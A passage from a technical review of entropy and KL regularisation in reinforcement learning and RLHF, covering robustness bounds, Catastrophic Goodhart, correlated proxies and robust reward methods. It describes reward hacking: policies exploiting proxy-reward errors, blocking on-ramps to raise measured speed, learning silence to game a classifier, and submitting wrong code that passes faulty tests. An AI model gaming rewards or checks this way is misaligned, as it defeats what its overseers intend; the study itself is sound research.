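4. Apply the duality between entropy and worst-case rewards to the reductions, treating the action and the next state together. This produces the two entropy terms.

As printed, the result cannot be right for finite problems. With a reward of 1 at every step, the return is T under any dynamics. The logarithm of the reward is zero, so the right-hand side is T times the exponential of the total entropy of the actions and next states. That is larger than the left-hand side whenever anything is random. The error comes in the fourth step, where the proof converts the limit ε into a penalty without subtracting ε from the result. With the subtraction, the bound on the return under any P in the set is

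return ≥ T · exp( average of log r + total entropy − ε ),

where the average and the entropy are those under the nominal dynamics. A more random policy does raise this floor, so the idea behind the theorem survives.

The floor can be very low, however. If the dynamics do not change and all next states are possible, every ratio is 1 and the divergence at each step is log(number of actions × number of next states). Eysenbach and Levine's lemma sets ε equal to the total entropy of the actions and next states. With this ε, the set excludes even the unchanged dynamics unless the policy and the transitions are both uniformly random. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same missing constant in the reward set.

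The set needs a larger ε to include the unchanged dynamics. For example, suppose a policy chooses the ramp with probability 0.731 and the lift with probability 0.269, where each leads to one of two next states and their success rates are 0.9 and 0.6. The joint entropy of the action and next state is 1.00 nats per step, but ε must be at least log 4, or 1.39 nats per step. Over ten steps, the exponential of the entropy minus ε is at most 0.021. Even the smallest ε that includes the unchanged dynamics therefore guarantees at most about 2% of the maximum return.

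Two features of the transformed reward limit the theorem further. The logarithm of a zero reward is minus infinity, so the floor is zero in any task where the policy sometimes earns nothing at a step. The guarantee also applies to a different reward from the one used in training, as Eysenbach and Levine stress. When the transitions are equally random everywhere, a learner that trains on a reward g gets a guarantee about a reward proportional to exp(T·g). With T = 100 steps, training rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to rewards that differ by a factor of 22,000. To get a guarantee about the intended reward, the designer has to train on its logarithm and, in general, know how random each transition is.

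The set does include some changes that KL sets exclude. Its definition divides nominal probabilities by changed ones, so the adversary can introduce an outcome that the simulator never produces, such as the lift fire, but cannot make a possible transition impossible. Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether entropy bonuses protect against the usual KL sets.

### Obstacles and alternative routes

Their experiments support the intuition more than they support the theorem. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and a barrier appeared on the table only at test time. A policy trained by soft actor-critic pushed the puck along many routes and often got around the barrier. A deterministic policy from TD3, a related algorithm without an entropy bonus, almost always hit it.

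Adding noise to a deterministic policy does not have the same effect as entropy training. In a navigation task, the entropy-trained agent moved predictably past heavily penalised regions and then varied its route where that was safe. It often avoided an L-shaped obstacle that was absent in training. The standard policy with added Gaussian noise could also avoid the obstacle, but only by entering the penalised regions.

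Eysenbach and Levine also searched for the worst displacement of the hole in a peg-insertion task. Policies trained with and without an entropy bonus both succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 to 2 centimetres only the entropy-trained policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. In the test where the puck was pushed off course mid-run, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large disturbances. The puck test is the most informative comparison because it varies the coefficient within one algorithm, whereas soft actor-critic and TD3 differ in other ways too. With changed body masses, a large coefficient was at least competitive with two earlier methods that train an explicit adversary.

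The theorem does not cover the barrier experiment, because a solid barrier makes some previously possible movements impossible, which makes the divergence infinite. The benefit seems to come from having several routes. Suppose two identical ramps each have a success rate of 0.9, and a wall blocks one of them. A robot that always uses the left ramp earns 0 if the wall blocks that ramp, while a robot that tosses a coin earns an expected 0.45 wherever the wall is. The coin toss gives a better worst case, but if the wall is equally likely to block either ramp, both robots earn the same on average. In longer tasks, a randomised policy can also try something else after hitting the wall, while a deterministic policy may repeat the same move forever.

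This mechanism depends on the uniform reference. A KL penalty towards a reference that takes the left ramp 99% of the time pulls the policy towards that ramp, and the policy gradually stops using the alternative. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a KL penalty towards a language model or any other reference that strongly favours some actions.

### No penalty on the policy alone equals a worst case over the dynamics

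Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that entropy bonuses cannot do for the dynamics what they do for the reward. Let Ω(π, P₀) be any regulariser that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics and is not zero everywhere. Then no uncertainty set satisfies

min over P in the set of J(π; P, r) = J(π; P₀, r) + Ω(π, P₀)

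for every reward r. The set may itself depend on the policy and the nominal dynamics, so even a very flexible choice of set does not help.

A constant reward is enough for the proof. If every action in every state earns 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is 10 under all dynamics, so the worst case is also 10. The equation can then hold only if Ω is zero for every policy. A KL penalty of 0.5 would give a value of 9.5, which is not the return under any dynamics. The theorem covers KL penalties towards any fixed reference and bonuses for the entropy of the policy, the states it visits, or both.

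Since the result concerns equality, it leaves room for lower bounds, and Ashlag and colleagues prove one themselves. It uses state entropy, the entropy of the distribution d₀ over the states that the policy visits under the nominal dynamics. With S states, a coefficient α and the visits rescaled to sum to 1, the expected reward per visit under changed dynamics is at least

exp( E₀[log r] + α(entropy of d₀ − log S) − ε ).

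This holds for all dynamics whose distribution over visited states, d, satisfies

α log( (1/S) Σₛ (d₀(s)/d(s))^(1/α) ) ≤ ε.

The set here, unlike Eysenbach and Levine's, contains the unchanged dynamics at ε = 0, and the bound keeps the term −ε. The first part of the proof shows, without using a regulariser, that the logarithm of the reward per visit is at least E₀[log r] − KL(d₀||d). State entropy enters only when Ashlag and colleagues then bound this KL using their measure of the set, which weights all states equally.

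The floor falls quickly when a policy visits few states. In a grid of 100 squares, if a policy spends equal time on 20 of them, the floor drops by a factor of five at α = 1, even with ε = 0. At α = 0.1 it drops by only 15%, but the same ε then permits much smaller shifts in the visits. Adding policy entropy with the same coefficient leaves the set unchanged and never raises the floor. This comparison does not show that policy entropy is useless, because Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight, and policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

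They also construct, for any entropy coefficient, a problem in which the regularised policy's conditional value-at-risk is worse than the unregularised policy's by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 2 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01, for an average of 0.99. The unregularised policy always takes the safe action. With an entropy coefficient of 1, the best policy takes the risky action 49.75% of the time. This lowers its average reward by only 0.005, but its average over the worst 1% of runs falls from 1 to −48.75.

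The example also answers part of the question that Eysenbach and Levine left open, by showing that an entropy bonus can lower the worst-case return over a small KL set. If the true probability of the bad outcome is 0.05, a change of only 0.041 nats, the gamble is worth −3.05 on average. The regularised policy then earns about −1.0, while the unregularised one still earns 1.

### When broader coverage helped

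Ashlag and colleagues tested policies trained without regularisation, with policy entropy, and with state entropy plus some policy entropy for stability. For each type of regularisation, they chose the largest coefficient that reduced performance in the training environment by less than 5%. They used 25 random seeds and 200 test episodes per policy, in a grid world called MiniGrid and a simulated pushing task called Pusher.

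| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| A large wall in the grid | State entropy clearly best |
| Small obstacles scattered over the grid | Both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more |
| A new goal position in the grid | Policy entropy helped, state entropy helped more |
| A wall across the best route in Pusher | State entropy clearly best |

Policy entropy mostly adds variation around a single route, which is enough to get past small scattered obstacles. State entropy rewards reaching different places, so the policy is more likely to have learned a route that avoids a large wall. The large walls again fall outside the corresponding theorem, because a square inside the new wall has d = 0, and the ratio d₀/d is infinite if the policy visited that square before the wall was added. The experiments support broad coverage as a practical method but do not test the lower bound.

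The benefit also depends on good estimates of state entropy. With only four runs per estimate in Pusher, state entropy lost its clear advantage over policy entropy and could do worse. Performance in the training environment hardly changed, so a designer would not notice the problem without testing altered environments. With n runs and D state dimensions, the usual estimator's error shrinks as n^(−1/D). With six dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as many runs, compared with four times as many for estimating the expected return. Estimating the entropy from one run at a time can reward the wrong behaviour, because a deterministic policy that takes the longest path to the goal visits the most states.

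### Penalties that depend on the value function

A regulariser can match a worst case over the dynamics if it depends on the values of the next states, and therefore on the reward. For the ramp, an adversary with a KL radius of 0.1 can lower the success rate by 0.157. If success has value 1 and failure has value 0, this lowers the expected return by 0.157. If failure has value 0.9 because the robot can try again, the expected return falls by only 0.016, and if success and failure have the same value, it doesn't fall at all. The policy and the nominal dynamics are the same in all three cases, so no function of those two alone can give the right penalty.

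*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the earlier work on policy penalties and reward errors to include transition errors. Its theorem applies to uncertainty sets in which the adversary chooses separately for each state. A policy's robust value then equals its value under the nominal model with two penalties subtracted at each state, the earlier one for reward errors and a new one for transition errors. The new penalty is the largest drop in the expected value of the next state that the permitted transition errors can cause, so it depends on the value function as well as the policy.

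If the transition errors form a ball of radius α, the second penalty has a closed form:

α · γ · ‖v‖ · ‖π(·|s)‖,

where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of state values and ‖π(·|s)‖ that of the action probabilities. The learner can subtract this number instead of searching for the worst dynamics. In a five-by-five grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search, and the values agreed.

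The closed form gives the wrong value when the reward is constant. With two states, one action, a reward of 1 everywhere, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, solving the recursion with the penalty gives a value of 8.87, although the return is 10 under any dynamics. The value is too low because the ball includes errors that do not sum to zero, so the adversary can make the probabilities sum to less than 1. If the errors must sum to zero, ‖v‖ becomes the norm of v after subtracting its mean, and this norm is zero when all states have the same value. The general theorem is unaffected because it allows sets with that restriction.

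The planning method's conditions are also strict. To guarantee convergence, Derman and colleagues require α to be below (1−γ)/(γ√S), which is about 0.0001 for 10,000 states and γ = 0.99. They also limit α to a minimum over pairs of vectors, so that higher values of the next states never lower the result. They describe the meaning of this minimum as unclear, but it is the smallest transition probability from the state. If any state cannot be reached in one step, as in a grid where each move reaches only neighbouring squares, the second condition allows no transition uncertainty.

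An earlier paper, Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a lower bound instead of an equality. The learner estimates a separate transition model from each of n episodes. The adversary may then choose any distribution over models within a Wasserstein distance α of these n estimates. For every policy, the worst-case value is at least the average value under the estimated models minus κα, where κ depends on the policy and is at most

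βγR_max/(1−γ)².

Here R_max is the largest reward and β is a nonnegative constant. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, the deduction can be as large as 90α. Returns then cannot exceed 10, so the floor is useful only when α is below about 0.11.

Derman and Mannor suggest subtracting an easily computed upper limit on κ. But this limit is the same for every policy, so subtracting it does not change which policy comes out best. It only gives a lower bound on the performance of the policy that does best on average over the estimated models. Only subtracting the exact κ could make the learner choose a more robust policy, and the theorem gives no way to compute it.

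They also show how large the radius α must be to guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that the robust value does not exceed the expected return on new models from the same source. When m, the number of states times the number of actions, is above 2, this radius shrinks as n^(−1/m). With ten states and two actions, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data.

### What a lower bound is worth

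The impossibility theorem is consistent with the lower bounds because it rules out only equality. Researchers still disagree about how much protection a lower bound provides.

A lower bound alone is easy to obtain. Subtracting 0.5 from a policy's nominal return gives a valid floor for all dynamics that lower the return by at most 0.5. A KL penalty of 0.5 gives the same floor, but the size of the penalty depends on the policy's distance from its reference and has no particular connection to likely errors in the simulator. A policy identical to its reference has no penalty, but that does not make it less vulnerable to a wet ramp, and its floor covers only dynamics that do not lower its return at all.

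A bound is useful to a designer only if it covers plausible changes in the dynamics and is close enough to the true worst case that the policy with the best bound is also robust. The entropy results do not establish either property for ordinary KL sets, and the gamble example shows that the policy with the best regularised objective can be the less robust one.

An advantage of Derman and colleagues' equality is that the designer chooses the errors first and derives the penalty from them. This penalty must use the values of the next states, as an explicit adversary over the dynamics does. That is a reason for methods such as *DR-SAC* to keep a separate adversary alongside the entropy bonus. The remaining evidence for relying on the bonus alone comes from simulated tasks with several usable routes. Neither Eysenbach and Levine nor Ashlag and colleagues tested a KL penalty towards a reference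 that already prefers one route.

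## Whether staying close to a reference policy limits the harm of a wrong reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a reward model, which is learned from people's comparisons of responses. These scores are a proxy for what people want and always contain some error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states that the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF is to limit the consequences of this error. The reward model learned from a limited range of responses, so designers trust its scores only for responses like the reference model's. The paper cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which performance on the true objective began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large.

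For a proxy reward r and a price of b per nat, the best policy is the exponential tilt from the Gibbs formula:

π(y|x) ∝ ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/b),

where x is the prompt and y the whole response. At b = 0.5, a response that scores one point above another becomes e², or 7.4, times as likely relative to it. A high enough score can outweigh any positive starting probability. At this price, 6.9 extra points make up for a starting probability of one in a million.

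### Errors with a normal distribution

Let d be the amount by which the proxy exceeds the true reward. Suppose that over the reference's responses d is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The general reward-error inequality from the duality argument then limits the policy's expected error, for any B > 0, to

KL/B + (1/B) log E_ref[exp(B·d)] = KL/B + Bs²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at B = √(2KL)/s, which gives

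E_π[d] ≤ s·√(2 KL).

Reweighting the reference policy by exp(B·d) reaches this bound exactly, because it moves the average error to Bs² at a KL of B²s²/2. The expected error can therefore reach 0.2s at a KL of 0.02 nats, 2s at 2 nats, and 8s at 32 nats.

The true reward can still improve while the error grows. If the true reward V is also normal, with standard deviation v, and is independent of the error, the optimal policy raises V by v²/b and the error by s²/b. The proxy rises by more than V does, but weakening the penalty always increases V. Because V and the error are independent, the exponential splits into one factor for each, so the error does not affect how strongly the policy favours high V. Kwa and colleagues state a similar result for other light-tailed distributions, provided V has no upper limit.

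### Errors with a heavy tail

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding k falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−tk). The exponential moment is then infinite, so the bound fails. Kwa and colleagues prove that no other KL bound could replace it, because for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are distributions with arbitrarily high means and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

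For example, suppose the error exceeds k with probability 1/k² under the reference, for every k above 1. It exceeds one million with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to 0.001, and leaves the relative probabilities of responses on each side of the threshold unchanged, has a KL of

0.001 · log(10⁹) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

It adds about 2,000 to the expected error, because errors above one million average two million. If errors were normally distributed, the same KL could raise the expected error by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Rarer and larger errors take even less KL to exploit. Raising the chance of an error above one billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in a million adds the same amount to the expected error and uses only about 0.00003 nats.

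The result also applies to language models, because their transitions are deterministic and so a policy can produce any distribution over responses. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference as the KL goes to zero. Some policies therefore get an arbitrarily high proxy reward without doing any better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

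The theorem establishes less damage than the name suggests. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference has an expected true reward at most 0.1 lower, however wrong the proxy is. Training towards such a policy wastes effort but does little harm. Serious harm requires either a larger KL divergence or a true reward that is very low for some rare outcomes.

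Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat did too, but its scores for random sequences were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

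These tests suggest the extreme case is unlikely for those two models, but they measure rewards rather than errors, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the low-KL policies. Kwa and colleagues think a penalised learner is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL.

They are more worried about a fixed cap on the KL. Once the expected proxy reward is already large, they argue, a learner at the cap gains more by giving up response quality than by exploiting reward errors less often. This argument rests on a toy model, not a theorem. Bounding the reward would rule out heavy tails, but clipping it can introduce new errors. For instance, if a trading agent's profits and losses are clipped, it gets no extra penalty when a loss grows past the clipping limit.

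### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error and the true reward are not independent, because responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can cause trouble. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The error has standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors. However strictly the learner selects on the proxy, the average V approaches 1 and goes no further. (Kwa and colleagues print the limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the middling range.)

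Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow any kind of dependence and ask only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over what the reference does. They compare policies by their occupancy measures (discounted joint distributions over states and actions). In place of KL they use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the average under the new policy of (new frequency/reference frequency − 1). Their theorem is

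true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1−ρ²)·χ²) ],

where the gains are relative to the reference and each σ is a standard deviation under it.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1−ρ²) times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Average this equation under the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average is at most √χ².
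3. Solve for the true reward.

The guarantee therefore requires the proxy gain to exceed the deduction. No policy's rescaled proxy gain can exceed √χ², so at a correlation of 0.5 the gain must reach 87% of that maximum before the theorem rules out a loss.

The choice of divergence can matter greatly even when the proxy is wrong about only one response. Suppose half of the reference's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The proxy matches the true reward except on one bad response, which has a probability of one in a million and a proxy score of 20. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference is still 0.999. With a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy gives that response 99.6% of the time, and the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.003. No other KL coefficient brings the true reward above about 0.61, because a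 coefficient large enough to suppress the bad response also limits how far the policy can shift toward good ones. Subtracting √χ² instead, with the theorem's coefficient (0.02 here), gives a policy whose responses are good 99.7% of the time.

A policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives one time in a million has a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats from the reference, but a χ² divergence of about a million. In the heavy-tail example, the step with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats also has a χ² divergence of a million. A χ² penalty limits the expected error as long as the error has finite variance, a condition the 1/k² tail narrowly fails to meet.

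The other change, from actions to occupancy, matters when decisions affect later states. In a simulation of blood-glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Small action divergences add up over a run. With γ = 0.99, an average of 0.01 nats per step allows a divergence of up to 1 nat between the occupancy measures. A strong enough action penalty would prevent this drift, but it would also penalise changes that never lead to bad states.

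Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed, and an unpenalised policy blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could go faster. The RLHF test used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives median true rewards over five seeds, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
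|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from using occupancy, while in the tomato grid, switching from KL to χ² contributed more. In RLHF, where a whole response counts as one action and the occupancy and action penalties therefore coincide, χ² beat KL by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The table reports each penalty at the coefficient that scored best on the true reward, which a designer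 would not have.

### A reference that imitates people

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is worth staying near. In RLHF, the reference is usually a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model and still behave unlike the people it imitates.

Training an imitator makes KL(people||imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy||imitator) small, but together they don't limit KL(policy||people). Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator takes it once in 22,026 times but otherwise matches them. KL(people||imitator) is then about 0.00005 nats. For a policy that always takes the action, KL(policy||imitator) is 10 nats and KL(policy||people) is infinite.

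An imitator has good reason to leave such probabilities above zero, because it can't be sure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to shorter ones. If an event has never occurred in the data, the data can't rule out the hypothesis that people behave normally until it occurs and then pursue the reward by any means. The imitator must therefore give this hypothesis some weight, which depends on how many extra bits a program needs to describe the switch.

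A policy that waits for the event and then maximises the reward therefore incurs a one-off KL divergence from the reference policy, roughly proportional to those bits. The bound on this divergence does not increase if the policy maximises the reward for longer. More data helps only by making the simplest event still to come more complex, and this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

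In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a policy played a teacher in a text conversation and received more reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The language model Mixtral generated the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token. A small penalty had no effect once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, and a large one stopped it from learning at all. They then built a policy that could not exceed a limit on total KL divergence in each 256-token conversation.

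With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and after a few silent turns Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing it added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the policy was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's transcript above the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of pairs and above the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%.

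They also found that longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their KL per token was lower. A designer who monitors only KL per token would miss the problem.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can use a small KL budget to move an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. But Mixtral is far from the idealised imitator, and the high reward for silence was not what made silence simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore does not test the claim that policies close to the maximum reward have short descriptions. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it had learned too little, which leaves three runs at each budget.

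As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If any model in the set gives an action zero probability, a policy that takes that action has infinite KL from the imitator. As long as the set contains the correct model, which holds with high probability for a suitable setting, a limit on KL from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the people. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

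Replacing KL with total variation distance would make matters worse. A limit of 0.05 on that distance lets a policy take a disastrous action 5% of the time even if a perfect reference never takes it.

### Putting the worst case on the reward or the data

Robust methods try to make the training signal itself more conservative. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces each response's single score with a distribution of possible scores, such as those from several reward models. An adversary may change this distribution, with a penalty of b per nat of KL divergence. The learner should then use the entropic risk of the score, −b log E[exp(−r/b)], which for a normal distribution equals the mean minus variance/(2b). At b = 1, a response with a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 gets 0.78, while one with a mean of 1.0 and a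 standard deviation of 0.2 gets 0.98.

The formula connects three existing ways to combine reward models. A very large penalty on the adversary gives the average of their scores, a very small one gives the lowest score, and normally distributed scores give the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues use the same b for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two values can differ. When they are equal, weakening the policy's penalty also makes the reward more pessimistic.

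The normal formula can be too pessimistic when b is small. Suppose eight reward models give a response 2 points and two give it −1. At b = 0.25, the exact formula gives −0.60, whereas the normal version gives −1.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five models. If all the models share a mistake, their scores agree and the deduction is close to zero. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments.

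Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that preparing for the lowest possible reward is often too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is how much less the chosen policy earns than the best policy under the same altered reward. An adversary alters the reward by changing the scores of each prompt's responses by up to δ in total.

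Suppose the proxy gives three responses scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and let δ = 1. A learner that maximises its worst-case reward chooses the first two equally often, because the adversary subtracts δ from the score of the most likely response. A learner that minimises its worst-case regret chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so it still hedges but makes more use of the proxy's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy's ranking is correct, the regret-minimising learner never earns less true reward than the learner that maximises worst-case reward.

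Real prompts have too many possible responses for this calculation, so the paper's algorithm adds a bonus to sampled responses whose score is high relative to their probability. The KL from the initial model sets the size of δ, so the algorithm allows for larger errors in the reward as the policy drifts further.

They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on one reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. The table gives each method's best score on the stronger model, measured as improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five seeds.

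| Method | Best evaluation score | Proxy score at that point | KL at that point, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, δ growing with KL | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.47 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.82 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.23 |
| Reward ensemble, penalised for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.19 |
| Reward ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.34 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.26 |

Preparing for the worst-case reward did worse than using no robustness, which supports the objection to it. The regret method beat GRPO moderately, and its advantage depended on two refinements. A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one sampled response, reached 1.17. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to choose settings, so the method relied on some information about the reward that it was supposed to do without. None of the training losses included a KL penalty, so the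 comparison does not show whether the method improves on that standard safeguard.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train against an adversary that can change the mix of prompts and human comparisons within a set total variation distance. The learner gives more weight to the examples in each batch on which it does worst. They apply this method to the reward model and then to the policy, and they keep the KL penalty. This protects against a change in the questions users ask, but not against the reward model overrating a response to a familiar prompt, because the adversary can't change a response's score.

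The reward models were trained on 400,000 comparisons and tested on a separate benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% with ordinary training to 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, a difference about as large as the standard errors. Accuracy on reasoning rose more, from 66.8% to 71.4%. At a radius of 0.4 the average fell to 61.0%, and at 1.0 to 46.4%. A radius of 1 allows every possible mix of the examples in a batch, so the learner can end up training only on the worst one.

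Robust PPO gave small and irregular gains on two other test sets, at best from 66.9% to 68.1% and from 59.9% to 61.6%. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, benefited more, and its score on one of those sets rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4.

### Training without the penalty

Wang and colleagues leave out the KL penalty because, they argue, keeping a policy near a reference suppresses useful improvement and avoids the question of which objective the policy should pursue. They keep clipping, but it only restrains each update relative to the previous policy. The runs in their table were 27 to 39 nats from the initial model at their best point. If the reward errors were normally distributed, 32 nats would permit an expected error of up to eight standard deviations. Without the penalty, limiting the harm of a wrong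 reward therefore depends mostly on how accurate the reward is and when someone stops training.

The case for omitting the penalty is different when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or code that has to pass tests. The check works the same way however far the policy has moved from the reference, so a designer has less reason to trust it only when the two are close. The reward is also either 0 or 1, so its distribution can't have heavy tails.

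The penalty can greatly reduce the success rate in this setting. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. With a penalty of 0.2 per nat, the best policy solves it only 13% of the time, while without a penalty it always does. But the same arithmetic applies to wrong answers that pass the check. If a faulty set of tests passes a wrong program that the reference writes once in 10,000 attempts, a policy can submit that program every time with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference. A KL penalty suppresses a rare correct solution and an equally rare exploit by the same amount, so omitting the penalty is safe only if the policy is unlikely to find wrong answers that pass the check.
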